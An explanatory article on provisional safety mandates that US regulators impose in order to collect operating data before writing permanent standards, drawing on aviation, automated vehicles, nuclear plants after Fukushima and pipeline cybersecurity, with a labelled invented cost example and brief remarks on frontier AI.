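# Provisional safety mandates that collect data before permanent standards are set

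## What a provisional data-collecting mandate is

Under a provisional data-collecting mandate, a regulator imposes a binding duty at once, collects operating data while the duty is in force, and uses that data to write a permanent standard later. Safety regulators often encounter a new technology after companies have begun to use it. Some harm is plausible, but nobody outside those companies knows how often it occurs or which precautions would prevent it, because the relevant crash logs, test results and fault records are private. A permanent standard written at that point would be a guess, but waiting leaves the public unprotected, and the regulator may know little more five years later if no company has a duty to share its data. A provisional mandate is an attempt to avoid both outcomes. American regulators have used all or part of this approach for new kinds of aircraft, automated vehicles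 and contaminants in drinking water. Regulators now face the same problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Why agencies wait

In the United States, federal agencies usually make binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that gives its legal authority and either the proposed rule or the issues the rule would cover. Anyone may then submit written comments. An executive order recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, according to *Reg Map 2020* (2020), the official chart of the process. The agency must consider the comments, respond to them in the final rule and explain the rule's basis.

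In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, the law scholar Wansley (2016) explained why this process is hard to get through without facts. Courts have expanded the required "concise general statement" of a rule's basis into a reasoned explanation that must answer every material comment. The agency must also weigh costs against benefits and defend the rule in court. When Wansley wrote, regulators did not know whether fracking contaminates groundwater, whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit, or how autonomous vehicles would affect collision rates. An agency in that position cannot rebut a company that disputes its proposal, so it postpones the rule. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains the political power to resist a rule that the evidence may eventually justify.

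Wansley conceded that he could not prove this pattern in the abstract. He supported it with case studies of fracking and e-cigarettes, and with more tentative evidence from autonomous vehicles. Even if his account of the politics is wrong, rulemaking requires facts that an agency may lack early on. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) began from a similar starting point and concluded that producing the missing information should be a central part of the regulatory process, rather than something an agency hopes to finish beforehand.

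### The definition, and the other names for it

A provisional mandate is a legally binding rule that the regulator expects to replace and that produces data for the replacement.

Expecting a rule to be replaced also affects the data. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) argued in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that once everyone treats a decision as permanent, neither agencies nor outside researchers have much reason to pay for studies that could reopen it. They also acknowledged that a rule that may soon be weakened or dropped is harder to enforce, and that it is fair to ask why a company should spend money complying with it.

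Their paper also gives some idea of how often agencies do this. They assembled 32 American initiatives for revisiting existing rules, most of them in environment, health and safety, and found five that combined an advance commitment to re-evaluate a rule with a systematic effort to gather new facts for the re-evaluation. Some of the rest were "changing without learning", in which the agency altered or dropped rules without finding out what they had done. Others were "learning without changing". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety agency, had published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. Six more initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.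 An announced plan to replace a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule will be replaced.

McCray and colleagues searched for cases of "Planned Adaptation", a broader category than provisional mandates. It includes full standards that an agency reopens on a schedule, such as the national limits on air pollutants, where the rule in force between reviews is not a stopgap. Other fields use other names. In medicine the term is "adaptive licensing", which Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, summarised as earlier but conditional approval, closer observation of patients once the drug is on the market, and then a revised licence. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) used "planned adaptive regulation" for a conference that ranged from autonomous cars to synthetic biology, and published the conference report as *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*. Wansley wrote of an "experimentalist"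 model. Aviation regulators mostly use the names of their legal instruments and have no general term. The practice is hard to count because its names vary so much. McCray and colleagues called their search preliminary and expected that further work might find more cases, so their five are better read as a minimum for the kind of programme they had in mind.

### From trigger to permanent standard

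A provisional mandate that runs its full course has five steps.

1. Something triggers action before the facts are in. It may be an accident, a product that no existing rule fits, or a statute that orders the agency to act.
2. The regulator imposes an interim duty. Because it lacks data, it has to choose a duty that it can defend without them, which usually means a cautious one or a simple one.
3. Companies report. The regulator has told them which events or measurements to send, in what form and how soon.
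4. Analysts turn the reports into rates and causes. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues accepted, the people who reassessed the evidence worked apart from the people who decided what to do with the rule.
5. The regulator writes the permanent standard, and the interim duty ends. The data narrow this choice without making it. Wansley noted that even a good experiment resolves questions of fact only, and how much risk to accept in return for a benefit is a question of value.

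The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a standing instrument for this kind of work, the Special Federal Aviation Regulation (SFAR). The FAA's *Powered Lift Part 194 SFAR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines it as "an interim rule to address a unique situation". The powered-lift SFAR addresses the arrival of aircraft that take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes, and it is to stay in place for ten years while the agency gathers data. The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2023), which proposed the rule, describes a past practice that closely matches the five steps. When the agency lacks experience of a new operation, it allows a limited amount under conservative temporary rules, monitors it alongside the industry, and later makes a permanent change that improves safety.

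Many mandates stop short of the fifth step. Reports accumulate and nobody analyses them, or somebody does and the agency turns to other work.

### What the reports count

Whoever designs the third step has to set a reporting threshold, which is the level of harm, capability or concentration at which a company must report an event or measurement. For vehicles, the threshold might be a crash that sends someone to hospital, or any contact with another object. For drinking water it is a concentration of some substance, and for an AI model it could be the ability to carry out a dangerous task. Lowering the threshold raises the number of reports even if nothing has become more dangerous, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable without adjustment.

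Event counts also need to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which events could have occurred, such as miles driven or hours an AI agent has operated. Suppose one operator reports 10 crashes in a million miles and a larger operator reports 40 in eight million. The larger operator has four times as many crashes but half the crash rate, 5 per million miles compared with 10. A regulator that collected only crash counts would wrongly rank the larger operator as less safe.

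A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have, such as when two aircraft pass too close or a valve fails while the pipe behind it happens to be empty. Serious accidents are rare in a well-run industry, and a regulator who counts only those may wait many years for enough of them to reveal a pattern. Near misses are more common and can have the same causes. McCray and colleagues reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents independently of the FAA, examines near misses for this reason. But a near miss often leaves no wreckage or victims, so unless an instrument records it automatically, the regulator depends on the company to notice it and admit it.

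### Reports alone, or limits on conduct too

Some provisional mandates only require reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021, since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving but lets them keep driving as before. Others restrict what companies do while the data are collected. One example is an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict a type of aircraft, engine or part that has an unsafe condition. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019) required certain Boeing 737s to be inspected repeatedly for cracks and any cracks to be repaired.

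Wansley's own proposal is at the restrictive extreme. He wanted Congress to let agencies ban a risky new technology except in supervised experiments. Once the experiments ended, the agency would have to either begin a rulemaking or lift the ban.

Interim restrictions protect people directly, while a reporting duty alone protects them only indirectly, by alerting the regulator to trouble. But restrictions also affect what data the agency collects. If an interim rule forbids flights at night, the agency will learn nothing from operations about how dangerous night flights are, and a good safety record will apply only to daytime flights. A reporting duty alone lets the technology operate under the conditions that the permanent standard will have to govern, but any accidents may harm people whom a restriction might have protected.

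Mandates also differ in how they end. A dated mandate lapses on a stated day unless someone renews it. Gersen (2007) studied statutes of this kind in *Temporary Legislation*. An open-ended mandate lasts until the regulator replaces or withdraws it. The 737 directive was open-ended. AeroInside's *FAA issues Airworthiness Directive on cracks in pickle forks on Boeing 737NG* reported that the FAA considered it "interim action" and that the results of the first inspections would go to Boeing.

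An open-ended mandate can become the permanent standard if no one revisits it. Setting a date for the decision pushes regulators to decide, but the date may arrive before the data are good enough to inform them, and they can miss it. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-pollutant standards every five years, but the agency fell behind. McCray and colleagues found that several reviews began only after lawsuits, which the schedule had given plaintiffs grounds to bring.

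### Practices that resemble it

Voluntary reporting schemes also collect safety data from an industry, but nobody has to take part. McCray and colleagues showed the drawback in their account of how American drug regulators learned about side effects. A busy doctor had to suspect that the drug had caused the problem, doubt a treatment he or she had chosen, and take the trouble to file a report. Such reports can still reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor basis for calculating a rate, because the analyst does not know how many events went unreported or whether those events differed from the reported ones.

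Permanent reporting duties are also binding. A company may have to report its accidents every year for as long as it operates, and the agency may use the figures to choose inspection targets or publish statistics. Under a provisional mandate, however, the regulator has committed itself to using the data to write a standard. A company filling in the form may not notice the difference, since both duties may require the same facts.

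In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms try out a product under supervision, usually with some ordinary rules relaxed. The firms that apply are likely to be the ones most confident in their product, so the results may overstate how well the industry as a whole performs. A provisional mandate covers every company within its scope, including those that would never have volunteered. It can also relax some rules, as a sandbox might. The powered-lift SFAR, for example, loosens some pilot training requirements, but it applies to the whole category of aircraft.

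Interim final rules cause the most confusion because of their name. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used the term in Recommendation 95-4 for a final rule that an agency issues without prior notice and comment and opens to comment afterwards. The rule takes effect at once. The agency then reads the comments and, according to a later report for ACUS, must publish the rule in final form even if it changes nothing. Such rules are common. Wansley cited a count by Congress's auditors in which agencies used them for 15 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010.

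An agency issues an interim final rule before taking public comment on it. The agency may already consider the rule's content settled and hope to leave it unchanged, and the rule need not generate any operating data. By contrast, the FAA took comments before issuing its interim rule on powered-lift aircraft, but the rule's substance was provisional. The agency proposed the rule in June 2023 and published it about seventeen months later as *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024). An agency could combine the two approaches by using an interim final rule to impose a temporary duty quickly and collecting data under it. Wansley recommended this as a second-best strategy for new technologies, but he knew of no agency that had tried it.

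## Deciding whether to collect data before setting the standard

When an agency suspects that a new technology causes harm but does not know how much, it can set a permanent standard now, wait for better evidence, ask companies to report voluntarily, or impose a provisional mandate.

A permanent standard protects people soonest and tells companies what to plan for. It is the best choice when the agency can already be confident of the answer, for instance because compliance would cost less than the lowest plausible estimate of the harm. Gersen favoured temporary laws for new risks but accepted this point. If the first decision is probably right, having to make it again adds a second round of lawmaking and gives opponents a chance to end a good rule.

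Waiting spares the industry a burden that may prove unnecessary, and regulators can sometimes get evidence without a mandate. ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) suggests comparing states, or even countries, that already have different rules. Waiting also gives public alarm time to subside. Gersen reviewed research in which people overestimated risks that were new, vivid or recent, and rules written at such moments may be too strict. But he added that the public may have underestimated the danger before an accident, in which case the alarm corrects their earlier underestimate.

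Voluntary reporting is quick to set up and usually needs no new legal power. As with sandboxes, however, volunteers may not be typical, and randomisation solves only part of that problem. In ACUS's example, a few large employers agree to enrol some randomly chosen staff in a retirement plan by default, while their other staff have to opt in. The comparison would be sound for those employers but might not hold for those that refused to help.

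A provisional mandate avoids that problem and leaves the permanent decision open. But companies bear the cost of reporting and perhaps of interim limits, and the agency has to write two rules instead of one.

### The case for deciding in stages

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic account of why the timing is difficult. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that governments should rely less on forecasts and more on keeping their decisions reversible. *The Innovation State* (2015) applies similar reasoning to legal drafting and recommends three temporary instruments for adjusting the timing of rules: experimental regulations; sunset clauses, which end a rule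 unless someone renews it; and sunrise clauses, which delay a rule's start.

A provisional mandate helps with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma because the reports reduce the agency's ignorance. It may not help with the second half, because if the mandate only requires reports, people can become just as dependent on the technology as they would without the mandate.

Gersen wrote about statutes, but most of his reasoning also applies to agency rules. His main argument is that temporary laws can reduce error. A legislature that decides again after some years will have at least as much information as it had at first, so it is more likely to reach the right policy, provided that the dispute is about facts and not preferences. The gain is largest when the first decision is most uncertain. His second argument, a political one, is that legislators often cannot refuse to act after a frightening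 event, and a temporary law lets them act without permanently committing the country to a policy they wrote in a hurry.

Gersen also argued that temporary laws encourage honesty. Companies usually know more about their products than legislators do, and some have reasons to hide it. If a law must be renewed, those companies have to return to the same legislators, who can punish anyone who misled them the first time. He compared this to venture capital, where investors pay in instalments and can stop at each one. An agency with compulsory reporting still needs this incentive, because the companies write the reports.

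### An invented example

A made-up case shows how a few quantities interact to determine the value of waiting for data. Suppose a strict standard would cost 100 a year and remove a harm entirely. Without the standard, the harm is 300 a year with probability 0.25 and 20 a year with probability 0.75. The agency is planning for ten years and does not discount future costs.

If the agency has to decide today, the expected harm without a standard is 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 20 = 90 a year. That is less than the 100 a year the standard would cost, so the agency should not impose one. The expected harm over ten years is then 900, but there is a one-in-four chance that it will be 3,000, which the standard could have prevented for 1,000.

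Now suppose the agency requires reports for two years, at a cost of 5 a year, and learns the true level of harm from them. During those two years the expected cost is 95 a year, or 190 in total. Afterwards the agency imposes the standard if the harm is 300 and does nothing if it is 20. The expected cost falls to 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 a year, or 320 over the remaining eight years. The total over ten years is 510, which is 390 less than the cost of the best immediate decision.

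Each extra year of collection adds 55 to the total, with 5 for the reports and 50 because the expected cost that year is 90 instead of 40. If collection takes *n* years, the total is 400 + 55*n*. That reaches 900 when *n* is about 9.1, so collecting data first has no advantage if the agency needs about nine of the ten years to find the answer.

Data collection can take longer than planned. Under a temporary rule, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended its "price tests", which restrict the sale of borrowed shares when prices are falling, for certain securities so that it could study whether the tests worked (*Order Extending Term of Short Sale Pilot*, 2006). The SEC planned a one-year pilot from January 2005, but delayed the start to May so that firms could change their systems, and later moved the end from April 2006 to August 2007 (*Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule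 10a-1*, 2006). These changes extended the pilot from 12 months to 27. In the invented case, doubling the collection period from two years to four would raise the total to 620, so the approach can still be worthwhile despite a long delay when the stakes are this lopsided.

The agency could also impose the strict standard while it collects the data. Those two years would cost 210 (105 each), and the total would be 530. The table gives the ten-year cost of each choice.

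| Choice | If the harm is 300 a year | If the harm is 20 a year | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standard now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No standard | 3,000 | 200 | 900 |
| Reports for two years, then decide | 1,410 | 210 | 510 |
| Reports and strict standard for two years, then decide | 1,010 | 370 | 530 |

Protecting people during the study adds only 20 to the expected cost and takes 400 off the worst case, a trade many people would accept. But the figure of 530 holds only if the agency can still learn from the reports how much harm there would be without the standard, and a standard that prevents the harm also prevents the accidents the agency would have used to measure it. If the agency learns nothing, it will be as uncertain in the third year as it was at the start. Dropping the standard at that point brings the expected total to 930, which is worse than never having acted, and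 keeping it brings the total to 1,010.

An agency can still collect some data under a strict rule. Near misses may still occur, and laboratory tests may show what the technology does without the rule. ACUS suggested granting waivers to companies that try another approach, then comparing them with the rest. It also recognised the ethical difficulty of giving some people less protection than others so that an agency can learn from the difference.

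A temporary limit can also distort the data because, as Gersen pointed out, companies may put off expensive changes if they expect the rule to lapse. The rule then appears to achieve less than it would have if it were permanent, and legislators may wrongly drop it. He concluded that temporary laws provide better information when they do not change how people behave. If so, a reporting duty should produce less distorted data than interim limits, although companies may still act more carefully than usual during the study if they know their reports will shape the permanent standard.

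### Whether anyone will act on the data

Unlike the agency in the example, real institutions often do not make the right choice as soon as they have the facts. Gersen's own counterexample was a temporary tax credit for employers who hired certain workers, which Congress extended despite extensive evidence from researchers that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress did let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen knew of no comprehensive study of what happens when temporary laws come up for renewal, and said only that the quality of the second decision varies a great deal. Kysar (2011) was more pessimistic and argued that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

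In *Experimental Rules*, Gubler (2014) proposed meeting this objection by having an agency run the experiment instead of the legislature. He defined an experimental rule as one that ends automatically and whose express purpose is to generate data for choosing a long-term policy. A legislature can ignore the results of its own experiment, but if an agency's new rule disregards the agency's own data, a court may strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious". The argument is convincing, but it depends on the automatic ending, because without one the agency may never make a second decision that could be challenged.

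Agencies seldom write temporary rules to collect data before setting permanent ones. Gubler found that over ten years many agencies, including the SEC, did so less than 1 per cent of the time. He blamed politics, arguing that a temporary rule is worth less to the interest groups that lobby for it, or costs more to adopt. He wanted courts to be more lenient with experimental rules during the trial period, to give agencies a reason to choose them. His example was an SEC rule that would have let certain large shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. A federal court struck it down. Gubler thought the SEC should have adopted the rule as an experiment and the court should have let the experiment finish.

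The size of that leniency is open to dispute. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, found no principled basis for judges' reluctance to let financial regulators count the value of information, such as the saving of 390 in the invented example, as a benefit of a provisional rule. But their model also suggested that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment, while judges are too resistant. If they are right, courts should accept the kind of calculation made above but check its inputs, especially the assumption that the data will settle the question.

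### Whether the interim rule will harden

A common objection to provisional rules is that they become permanent by neglect. CGO's *Regulatory real options*, a think-tank essay, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 per cent of US regulations have never been updated. It adds that Congress has repeatedly extended the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law originally due to expire in 2005. Neither fact is conclusive. The Deloitte figure covers regulations in general, and a rule that nobody has updated may still be a good one. Temporary laws also sometimes expire on schedule. Gersen noted that Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004.

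*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would apply again if the temporary one lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. For a safety mandate, that permanent policy may be no rule at all. Legislators who find that unacceptable have a reason to renew the interim rule whatever the data show, so an expiry date alone does not guarantee a fresh decision.

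The harm done when a provisional measure becomes permanent depends on the measure. In the invented example, an interim strict standard that stays for all ten years, with reporting for the first two, has an expected cost of 1,010, the highest of any choice considered. A reporting duty that continues for ten years while the agency never acts costs 950, only 50 more than doing nothing. An agency that doubts it will revisit a provisional measure should therefore be more willing to impose a reporting duty than an expensive interim limit.

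Some critics worry instead that the rules will change too often. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that re-examining old rules was a luxury when their budgets were already too small for writing new ones. McCray and colleagues also speculated that companies would rather have a poor rule than a changing one, and that public-interest groups expect to be outspent if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposed temporary laws to nudge people out of old habits, but listed duplicated switching costs and lower-quality law among the disadvantages.

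Industry's objection may be easier to meet than it first appears. Morgan (2014) described a proposal for the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its standard for capturing and storing carbon dioxide every eight years, using experience from around the world. An industry group was alarmed at first, but accepted the idea once the proposers explained that revisions would leave existing operating licences alone unless a major risk was involved. The drawback is that plants licensed under the old standard continue to run under it, but the regulator keeps the flexibility it needs without creating the uncertainty that companies most fear.

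### When a provisional mandate is a poor choice

McCray and colleagues suggested reserving planned adaptation for cases with major factual uncertainties or very large costs and benefits. Even some of those cases are unsuitable.

Irreversible harm is one reason not to rely on a reporting duty alone. Without limits, whatever harm occurs during data collection goes unchecked, and in the invented example that harm is 600 if the true level is high. This may be tolerable if the damage can be repaired. It is much harder to defend if an aquifer is contaminated or many people die, because a better standard later does not help the people already affected. In such cases, the agency should impose strict interim limits or a permanent standard and accept that it will learn less.

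The technology can also become irreversible, as Collingridge feared. Suppose dependence on it grows during the two years of reporting, so the strict standard then costs 250 a year instead of 100. The expected total rises from 510 to 810. If the standard comes to cost more than 300 a year, the agency will not impose it even when the harm is high, and the reports have no value. Companies face a similar problem with interim limits. ACUS raised the case of a company that has already invested heavily in equipment required by the trial rule when the agency changes the rule. The company does not get its money back if the agency drops the requirement.

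A mandate is also a poor choice if its data cannot help the agency choose between the options. Suppose that small accidents are equally common whether the harm is high or low, and that the high level comes from a one-in-ten chance each year of a disaster costing 2,800. Even if the danger is real, there is an 81 per cent chance of two years without a disaster. Two such years would lower the agency's estimate of the probability that the harm is high only from 25 per cent to about 21 per cent, and the best decision would not change.

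More reports will not necessarily help, because the agency needs something to compare them with. ACUS called variation "the key to agency learning". If a mandate applies to every company from the same day, the agency can compare only the periods before and after it, and a fall in accidents may be due to better equipment that companies were going to buy anyway. The SEC's pilot covered some securities and not others, so the two groups could be compared over the same period. But safety agencies have less freedom to leave part of the public outside a rule.

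The last unsuitable case is a technology that changes faster than the data arrive, which the IRGC conference discussed as the "pacing problem". Particulate air pollution shows the favourable conditions. Human lungs did not change over the decades of research, and Congress funded a ten-year research effort to inform the scheduled reviews of the standard. McCray and colleagues reported that, over successive reviews, the agency moved from regulating all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness.

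If companies instead replace a product every two years with one whose dangers are unrelated to the old one's, the agency completes its study just as the findings go out of date. The ten-year total in the example is then 910, which is the cost of doing nothing plus the cost of the reports. Frontier AI comes close to this case because developers release each new model within months of the last. Collecting data can still be worthwhile if the agency measures something that carries over from one version to the next, such as how often operators switch off a safety control.

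## Choosing the legal instrument and how the mandate ends

The legal form of a provisional mandate affects how soon the duty begins, which companies it covers, how they can contest it, and what happens if the agency later does nothing. American agencies mostly choose among five instruments. The table gives typical speeds, excluding the time an agency spends deciding to act.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Who it covers | How a company can contest it |
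|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order demanding information | A statute or licence condition that lets the agency ask questions | Weeks | The companies that receive it | Object to the agency, or refuse and fight the penalty |
| Order to licensees | The agency's power to change a licence | Weeks to months | Existing licence holders | Ask the agency for a hearing, then go to a federal appeals court |
| Security directive | A statute on urgent threats to transport | Days to weeks | Operators that the agency designates | Petition a federal appeals court |
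| Interim final rule | Ordinary rulemaking power, plus an exception to prior comment | Weeks to months | Everyone in the category, including later entrants | Sue, arguing that the exception did not apply or that the rule is unreasonable |
| Ordinary rule with an expiry date | Ordinary rulemaking power | One year to several | Everyone in the category, including later entrants | Sue, mostly over the agency's reasoning |

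An order demanding information requires answers but lets the company keep operating as before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, issues such demands under section 50.54(f) of its regulations and uses the answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. NHTSA's Standing General Order is another example. An order to licensees changes how the company must operate. The agency can act quickly because it is amending licences it has already granted, but the order therefore does not cover a company that applies for its first licence a year later.

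Security directives are usually the fastest instrument because Congress removed most of the normal steps. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the security of pipelines and railways as well as airports, quotes the statute in its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*. If the head of TSA determines that a directive must be issued immediately to protect transport security, he or she issues it without public comment or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Executive orders requiring a cost-benefit analysis do not apply. The statute limits a directive to 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a group of senior officials from several departments, ratifies it. Few other agencies have a comparable power, so an agency that wants to bind a whole industry at once usually has to rely on the general exception to the requirement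 for prior public comment.

### Skipping prior comment for "good cause"

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking, lets an agency skip notice and comment when it has "good cause". The agency must find that prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and state that finding and its reasons in the published rule. It can also drop the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down by arguing that the finding was wrong.

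*Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes how agencies use the three grounds for skipping prior comment. They may call comment impracticable when a statutory deadline leaves no time for it, unnecessary when they are making technical corrections, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency. A lack of data about a new technology does not obviously fit any of these grounds, so an agency that wants to act for that reason needs something more, such as a recent accident or a deadline. Its case weakens with each month it waits, because it could have spent that month taking comments.

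Agencies often issue final rules without first publishing a proposal. GAO estimated from a random sample of 1,338 final rules issued between 2003 and 2010 that agencies had done this for about 35 per cent of major rules (which include those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more) and about 44 per cent of other rules. Among the rules issued without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77 per cent of the major ones and 61 per cent of the others. But in 84 of the 123 major rules that GAO examined closely, agencies cited a statute that authorised them to skip the proposal, prescribed the rule's content or set a tight deadline. An agency acting on its own judgement about an uncertain risk would have a weaker case for skipping the proposal than many of these agencies had.

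Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 of the 123 rules. For 26 of the 77, about a third, GAO found neither a published response nor a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health-care law and drew 4,627 comments. GAO called this a missed opportunity, since agencies that did respond often improved their rules. It also wrote that agencies are not obliged to respond, whereas the later report for ACUS treated publishing a final version as compulsory. GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond, but the office doubted that guidance would help much, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. An agency that intends to replace its interim rule should write that commitment into the rule, because the comment process is unlikely to force a second decision.

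An agency can issue an interim rule without planning to collect data. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing export limits by using data centres in third countries. The National Law Review (2026) reported that the rule was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

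The chip rule does produce some data. It requires licences for exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts buyers with US headquarters if monthly reports list the parties, products and quantities. But BIS announced the rule as a way to close a gap in existing controls, not to gather evidence for a later standard.

### The approval that reporting duties need

Good cause does not exempt an agency from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which has its own comment process. The Act's regulations, eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), require an agency to get approval and a control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons within 12 months or imposes identical reporting duties on them. This applies even if answering is voluntary.

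An agency may need approval even if its mandate covers fewer than ten companies. If the duty is in a rule of general applicability, the regulations "deem" it to involve ten or more persons, even if the rule covers only four companies. If the agency sends an order to all or most of an industry, the regulations "presume" that ten or more are involved. The different wording suggests that an agency could rebut the presumption for an order by showing that the industry has only six members, but could not do so for a general rule. Separately incorporated subsidiaries also count toward the ten if the first recipient is likely to pass the request on to them.

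Calling the exercise an investigation does not exempt it from approval, because the exemption for investigations requires an open case file on a particular party and does not cover inquiries into a whole industry. But an agency can send a question to a single company, or ask non-standard follow-up questions to clarify a report, without a new approval.

For a reporting duty that is not part of a proposed rule, the ordinary process has four steps.

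1. The agency publishes a notice of the planned collection and takes comments for 60 days.
2. It submits the collection to OMB with an estimate of the burden and publishes a second notice. OMB allows 30 days for comments and has 60 days to decide.
3. OMB approves the collection for at most three years, orders changes or refuses. If it misses its deadline, the agency can claim a control number valid for up to one year.
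4. At least 60 days before the approval expires, and after seeking comments again, the agency applies for renewal and explains how it has used the information. It may continue collecting while OMB considers the application.

The first approval takes about four months if OMB uses all its time. An agency proposing an ordinary rule loses little time, because it can take comments on the rule and the paperwork together. An interim final rule has no earlier comment period, so the agency must either go through the ordinary process separately or ask for emergency approval. For emergency approval, it must show in writing that the information is essential to its mission and cannot wait, and that the ordinary process is unworkable, for instance because delay would probably harm the public. OMB can then waive the comment periods. But emergency approval lasts at most 90 days, less than the roughly 120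 days the ordinary process can take, so the agency has to start preparing the ordinary application almost immediately.

Under the regulations in the eCFR, OMB also will not approve reports due more often than quarterly, or written responses due in under 30 days, unless the agency shows a statutory requirement or another substantial need. A duty to report incidents within a day needs that justification. The agency must also show that the information will have "practical utility", which depends partly on whether the agency can process it in time to use it. This is difficult to show before the data arrive, but the requirement gives the agency a reason to plan and fund the analysis in advance.

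If the approval lapses, nobody can penalise a company for failing to report, and a company can use the lapse as a complete defence at any stage. The rest of the mandate stays in force, so an open-ended mandate can keep restricting companies after it stops collecting data from them. Suppose an order with no end date takes effect on 1 January 2024 and requires companies to inspect equipment and report the results, under a three-year approval. If the agency forgets to renew the approval, from 1 January 2027 it can still penalise companies for failing to inspect, but not for failing to report. NHTSA's crash reports had a gap in approval.

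A reporting duty that Congress imposes directly by statute remains enforceable without a control number. Members of independent commissions such as the NRC and the SEC can override OMB's refusal by majority vote, but a control number obtained that way also lasts no more than three years.

### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, the NRC used an order demanding information, orders to licensees and an ordinary rule in turn. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high had cut off most of the plant's electricity. An NRC task force reported that July that American plants posed no imminent risk, but it made 12 recommendations. In February 2012, NRC staff proposed issuing orders for improvements that every plant needed and asking for information first where the need depended on the site.

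The NRC issued the orders and the information demands on 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the earthquake. According to NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), one order required operators to be able to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool indefinitely without the plant's permanently installed alternating-current power. The other required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools. The information demands required operators to inspect their defences against natural hazards, recalculate their flood and earthquake risks by current methods, and report on emergency staffing and communications. The NRC could justify the orders without those calculations because any plant might lose power for a reason nobody had predicted.

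The NRC proposed the permanent rule in November 2015 and published the final version in August 2019, more than seven years after the orders. The rule, section 50.155 of the NRC's regulations, extended the orders' requirements to future plants. Existing plants had already done most of the work, so the NRC estimated the extra cost at only about $110,000 per site, mainly for checking existing arrangements against the new text.

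The final rule was narrower than the staff had wanted. The NRC's 2015 proposal would have required operators to combine several sets of emergency guidelines into one response plan. The staff's draft final rule, which the commissioners received in 2016, would have required operators to consider the recalculated hazards. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported that three of the five commissioners rejected large parts of the draft. They objected that the staff had not properly applied the Backfit Rule, under which the NRC must normally show that a new requirement for existing plants would substantially increase safety at a justified cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

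The NRC concluded that the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection and that nothing learned since had changed this. It considered the recalculated hazards plant by plant in a separate process, which was nearing completion in 2019. The data therefore informed decisions about individual licences but not the general standard. That may have been the right use, since flood risk varies from site to site, but the two dissenting commissioners did not accept the cuts. An agency that collects data for a general rule needs to know beforehand what legal test the rule will have to pass. The NRC's experience also shows that a strong interim duty can make a permanent rule harder to justify under the Backfit Rule, because the more protection the interim orders provide, the less safety a permanent rule can add.

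### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline on the US East Coast shut down for a week. Until then TSA had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines, and it did not track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Later that month, TSA issued a directive requiring critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for weaknesses in their defences. A second directive, on 19 July 2021, required specific protective measures.

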